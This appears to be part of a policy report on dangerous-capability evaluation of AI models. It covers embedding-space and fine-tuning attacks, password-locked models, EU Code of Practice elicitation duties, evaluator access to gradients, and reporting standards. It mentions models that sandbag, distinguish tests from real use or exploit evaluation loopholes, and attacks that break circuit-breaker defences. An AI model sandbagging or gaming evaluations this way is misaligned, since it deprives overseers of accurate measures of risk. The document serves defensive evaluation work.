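| Embedding-space attack | Fine-tuning | Most likely explanations | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Succeeds | The capability is in the weights, with little to protect it | Withhold the weights unless equally capable models are already available |
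| Fails | Succeeds | Fine-tuning taught the capability, or the attack missed it | Treat the open model as dangerous, and investigate further before hosting it |
| Succeeds | Fails | Fine-tuning was too weak, the model resists it, or the vectors supplied the answers | Check for answer forcing, then improve the fine-tuning |
| Fails | Fails | The capability is absent, or both methods missed it | Release only if both methods have a good record on similar models |

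If fine-tuning and an embedding-space attack both elicit a capability, and the attack's target text did not contain the answers, the developer knows that the model did not need the fine-tuning data to learn it. A hosted version of the model may also be at risk, because a text prompt might elicit the same behaviour.

If fine-tuning is the only method that elicits a dangerous capability, the developer should consider how much training, money and data it required, because these affect how many people could do the same. Almost anyone could fine-tune a model for a few steps on harmless text, but far fewer people have millions of dollars and access to rare data.

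When only the embedding-space attack succeeds, the result is sometimes an artefact, but it may also mean that the model resists fine-tuning but not other attacks. If controls rule out answer forcing, the developer should use the higher score.

Two failed attempts to elicit a dangerous capability are more reassuring than one, but how much more depends on whether the two methods tend to miss the same models. If each method misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time and the misses are independent, both will miss it 4 percent of the time. If they always miss the same models, both will miss it 20 percent of the time. Both could miss the same model if, for instance, the evaluators had no good examples of the dangerous task to train on or test with. Before relying on two failed attempts to justify a release, a developer should check how often both methods miss the capability in the same password-locked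 models.

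## Evaluation standards

Under the European Union's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose AI (GPAI) models must evaluate them for systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. The safety and security chapter of an accompanying code, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), describes how developers can meet this duty. Signing the code is voluntary. Developers can also show in other ways that they comply with the Act, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

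The Act itself is binding, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler).

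### What the EU code requires

Developers that sign the Code must use elicitation techniques that are at least state of the art. These techniques must reduce the risk that a test shows less than the model can do, and the risk that the model deceives its evaluators, for instance by sandbagging. The Code's examples include fine-tuning, prompt engineering, tools, supporting software and more computation per answer.

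That list begins with "such as", whereas the glossary uses "including" to introduce a required minimum, so fine-tuning is not strictly compulsory. A developer that left it out would still have to show that its methods were state of the art and record its reasons for choosing them.

| Subject | Duty of developers that sign | Bearing on embedding-space attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elicitation | Use state-of-the-art techniques, with fine-tuning as one example | Permitted but not named |
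| Realistic attackers | At least match the elicitation abilities of relevant misusers | Most relevant if attackers could have the weights |
| Safeguards | Test them under adversarial pressure, for example from fine-tuning or jailbreaks | Could serve as one such test |
| Evaluators' access | Provide activations, gradients and versions with the fewest safeguards, where appropriate | Gradients are necessary for the attack |

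The appendix on model evaluations doesn't mention embedding-space attacks or soft prompts, and it doesn't call for an upper bound. The glossary describes elicitation as a way to accurately measure the full range of what a model "can likely" attain, which calls for a good estimate rather than a guaranteed maximum. The duty to match relevant attackers is similar to the more modest standard that Barnett and Thiergart thought evaluators could meet.

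Weak elicitation can also affect which models receive outside evaluation. A developer may skip this evaluation if its new model is at least as safe as an earlier one, a comparison that depends partly on benchmark scores. The developer has to allow a safety margin for measurement error, but a model that hides a capability could still score low enough to be exempt.

Outside groups already use the Code to grade companies. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight AI companies' reported methods with the Code's elicitation requirement. These methods include setting flexible token limits in cyber tests and measuring success rates over five attempts in weapons-related tests.

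### Guidance in the United States, Britain and the international report

The United States has relied on voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, released the second draft of *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) in January 2025. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* describes its contents as voluntary best practices, so the draft doesn't oblige developers to use fine-tuning, white-box methods or embedding-space attacks, or to match realistic attackers.

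NIST released two relevant drafts in November 2026. *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST, 2026), where SI stands for super intelligence, invites comments on how to evaluate uplift, the extra help that people get from a model. An attack on a model can't measure uplift by itself, because uplift depends on what people manage to do with the answers. The other draft is a taxonomy of attacks on machine-learning systems (NIST, 2026), which classifies them partly by what the attacker knows and can do. Evaluators could use such terms to describe the access that an attack assumes.

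The elicitation protocol from AISI, the British institute, is advice for people who run elicitation experiments. The techniques described earlier, such as planning prompts, tools and repeated attempts, work through ordinary inputs. AISI's research goes beyond ordinary inputs. Some of its staff worked on the study by Che and colleagues, which tested attacks on input vectors and weights, and Casper and colleagues list a 2025 AISI paper among those that cover tampering tests for open models.

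The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews scientific evidence and does not set requirements. According to Tse and colleagues' summary, the report finds that testing before release has become harder because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. This strengthens the case for methods that don't rely on a model's cooperation, though these can also fail, as the soft prompt did on password-locked models with circuit breaking.

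### Models that people can reach only through an interface

People who prompt a hosted model can't supply raw vectors, so researchers disagree about whether an embedding-space attack tests it fairly. Che and colleagues argue that tampering attacks are still useful, on the engineering principle of testing beyond the expected stress. Evaluators can't try text attacks that don't exist yet, but a model that fails under tampering may have weaknesses that a future text attack could exploit. If the weights leak, attackers may also gain more access than the developer intended, and some developers let customers fine-tune hosted models.

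Schwinn and Geisler call embedding-space attacks unrealistically strong for testing proprietary models. If a standard required models to withstand one, every model they tested would fail.

A test that every model fails can't help a regulator choose between them. Let $D$ mean that typed prompts can make a model dangerous, and $F$ that the model fails the embedding-space test. Then

$$P(D \mid F) = \frac{P(F \mid D)\,P(D)}{P(F \mid D)\,P(D) + P(F \mid \text{not } D)\,P(\text{not } D)}.$$

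If every model fails, both conditional probabilities on the right are 1 and the formula reduces to $P(D)$, so the regulator learns nothing from the test.

The framework by Tse and colleagues also treats the two kinds of release differently. Developers can assess a proprietary model as they intend to run it, with its system prompt, refusal training and monitoring in place. For an open model, they have to consider what a well-resourced attacker could extract from the weights.

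The circuit-breaker case also gives some support to Che and colleagues. Schwinn and Geisler mention that outside testers were finding human-written jailbreaks that worked on the circuit-broken models, so those models were vulnerable to text attacks too. But this is weak evidence, because an attack that succeeds on every model will succeed whether or not text attacks can. Che and colleagues acknowledge that tampering and text attacks may work through different mechanisms.

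A standard could avoid much of the dispute by measuring refusal and capability separately. An unlimited attack may get almost any model to comply, but it can't draw out knowledge the model lacks, provided controls rule out answer forcing. When O'Brien and colleagues attacked the internal vectors of their filtered models, they had no success on the cloze test. The objection that every model would fail is therefore much weaker against a standard that scores the answers than against one that counts refusals.

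For a hosted model, evaluators could first check whether the model has the dangerous capability, using white-box methods if necessary. If it does, they would test the safeguards through the same interface that users have, with the budgets and skills of realistic attackers. The Code already treats elicitation and safeguard testing as separate tasks.

Many developers can check for a dangerous capability more easily by testing a helpful-only version of the model, which has had no refusal training and so answers dangerous questions without an attack. An embedding-space attack is more useful when no such version exists, when the developer has tried to remove the knowledge, or when evaluators suspect sandbagging.

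Schwinn and Geisler propose using the attack as a sanity check on claims about defences, a use that doesn't require a pass mark. An unlimited attack should usually succeed, so a reported success rate of 10 percent is a reason to examine the attack before crediting the defence.

A standard could also measure how much effort an attack takes instead of whether it eventually succeeds. This requires choosing a unit, and Casper and colleagues list tokens, steps, compute and effort as possible measures of a tampering attack. The choice could change how models rank. For example, a small model might withstand twice as many steps as a large one but still take less compute to break, because each step uses less.

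### Access for outside evaluators

An embedding-space attack requires more access than a chat window provides, but not a copy of the weights. At each step, the evaluator needs to submit vectors, specify a target, and receive the loss and its gradient with respect to those vectors. The evaluator also needs to generate replies from the vectors and convert ordinary text into embeddings as starting points for the search. To trace the source of the answers, the evaluator needs information about the training data and, ideally, a comparison model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

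The Code covers much of this. Besides gradients and activations, evaluation teams should get, where appropriate, the model's raw output scores, its written reasoning, relevant training data and earlier test results. They should also have enough time, which under the Code means at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Outside evaluators are entitled to the same resources. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) compares companies' practices with these requirements. Gradients are of little use for this attack if the evaluator can't also submit vectors, so an access agreement should mention both.

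A developer can provide this access through an interface on its own servers. Suppose a model has 8 billion weights and the soft prompt has 20 vectors of 4,096 numbers each. At every step, the evaluator sends 81,920 numbers and receives a gradient of the same size. Over a search of 500 steps, the evaluator receives about 41 million numbers, roughly 0.5 percent of the number of weights in the model.

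If the evaluator optimises separate vectors for each of 300 requests, the interface returns about 12 billion numbers, which is more than the number of weights in the model. A developer might therefore want to limit how many gradients it gives out, although this count doesn't measure how much of the model an outsider could reconstruct.

The developer could also keep the gradients on its servers. The evaluator would submit the starting vectors, the targets and the search settings, and the developer's software would return only the losses and the replies. This reveals less about the model, but the evaluator has to trust software that may contain mistakes.

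When the interface does return gradients, the evaluator can check them. For a small step of size $h$ in direction $u$, the loss should change by about

$$\mathcal{L}(e + hu) - \mathcal{L}(e) \approx h\,\big(u \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}\big).$$

If $u \cdot \nabla_e \mathcal{L}$ is $-0.4$, a step of $h = 0.01$ along $u$ should lower the loss by about 0.004. A very different result would suggest a fault in the interface. When the gradients stay on the server, the evaluator could ask the developer to run the same software on a password-locked model and see whether the software recovers the hidden score.

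The Code also describes security measures for any interface that can reach unreleased weights. The developer should authorise each person and program explicitly, use multi-factor authentication, check access rights at least every six months and limit the rate of output where appropriate. Developers may not store or analyse evaluators' test inputs and outputs without permission.

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, recommends that developers, evaluators and policymakers agree on common definitions of black-, grey- and white-box access. It also advises them not to let security concerns impede evaluations critical for safety.

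External evaluators could also work inside the company, with employee-like access to internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period. The AI Office calls this embedded evaluation, a term unrelated to embeddings. The European Commission's *Call for participants* announces a workshop on the idea for January 2027. It leaves open what access evaluators should have, how long it should last, what they may publish, and when a company may delay or redact their findings. Redaction could be especially problematic for embedding-space attacks, because a success rate means little without details of the search.

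The AI Office also plans to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes a July 2026 workshop at which experts from 19 organisations discussed a proposal. They responded positively overall but raised concerns, including how to score financial and managerial independence.

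### What a report of an attack should state

Tampering tests have no standard procedure. Casper and colleagues note that the results depend on the settings, the variety of attacks and the measure of success, which makes studies hard to compare. They also warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to game evaluations with superficial safeguards. Evaluators can use the four premises of the upper-bound argument as a guide to what they should report.

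| Premise | What to report |
|---|---|
| Containment | The number and position of the vectors, any limit on their size, whether one soft prompt serves all requests, and whether the attack adapts during a conversation |
| Search | The objective, optimiser, step size, starting points, number of steps and restarts, and results of all runs |
| Attribution | The targets, the split between optimisation and test questions, and the results of controls for answer forcing |
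| Relevance | The test, the judge and its error rates, the number of replies per request, and any tools or multi-step tasks |

As the circuit-breaker results showed, a success rate is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the optimiser, the starting point and the number of replies. Schwinn and Geisler generated several replies during a single search because this took less computation than restarting it. Restarts explore different regions of the embedding space, so a report should count them separately from extra replies. It should also give both the success rate for a single reply and the rate at which at least one of several replies succeeds.

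Evaluators can show whether more searching would help by reporting how the best score changes with the number of restarts. If the best score is 30 percent after one restart, 38 after two, 45 after four and 51 after eight, it was still rising when the search stopped. If the scores are instead 30, 41, 43 and 43 percent, restarts of that kind had stopped helping.

The report should include a fine-tuning result on the same test questions, with similar computation and the same number of trials. If users can't fine-tune the model, the training material should leave out the answers. The report should also identify the exact model version. Tse and colleagues recommend repeating the affected tests after any material change to the training data, training methods, architecture, tools or form of release.

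Publishing every detail could help attackers, especially if the report includes a working soft prompt for an open model. The Code allows developers to remove material from public summaries if publishing it would weaken safeguards. Evaluators can still give regulators the code and full settings, and publish enough for readers to judge how thorough the search was.

Finally, the report should describe the result of an embedding-space attack as a lower bound on the score that someone who controls the input vectors can reach. The result is not necessarily an upper or lower bound on the score that typed prompts can reach. If the vectors supplied some of the answers, it also isn't a lower bound on the knowledge stored in the model.

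To call a score a conservative estimate for typed prompts, evaluators should report how often the same procedure matched or exceeded the best text attack on similar models, and whether that attack was new to the people who designed the procedure. A record without exceptions still leaves some uncertainty. If the procedure has succeeded on $n$ independent models, the highest exception rate $q$ that is still reasonably compatible with that record satisfies

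$$(1 - q)^n = 0.05.$$

For 20 models, $q$ is about 14 percent, and for 60 it is about 5 percent. Versions of the same model don't count as independent.

Suppose an embedding-space attack raises a model's score from 30 to 55 percent, fine-tuning raises it to 62 percent, and controls rule out added knowledge. If the weights are open, evaluators can report that attackers can reach at least 62 percent. If the model is available only through a text interface, and the same fine-tuning procedure has matched or beaten the best text attack on 38 of 40 similar models, evaluators can call 62 percent a conservative estimate and mention the two exceptions.
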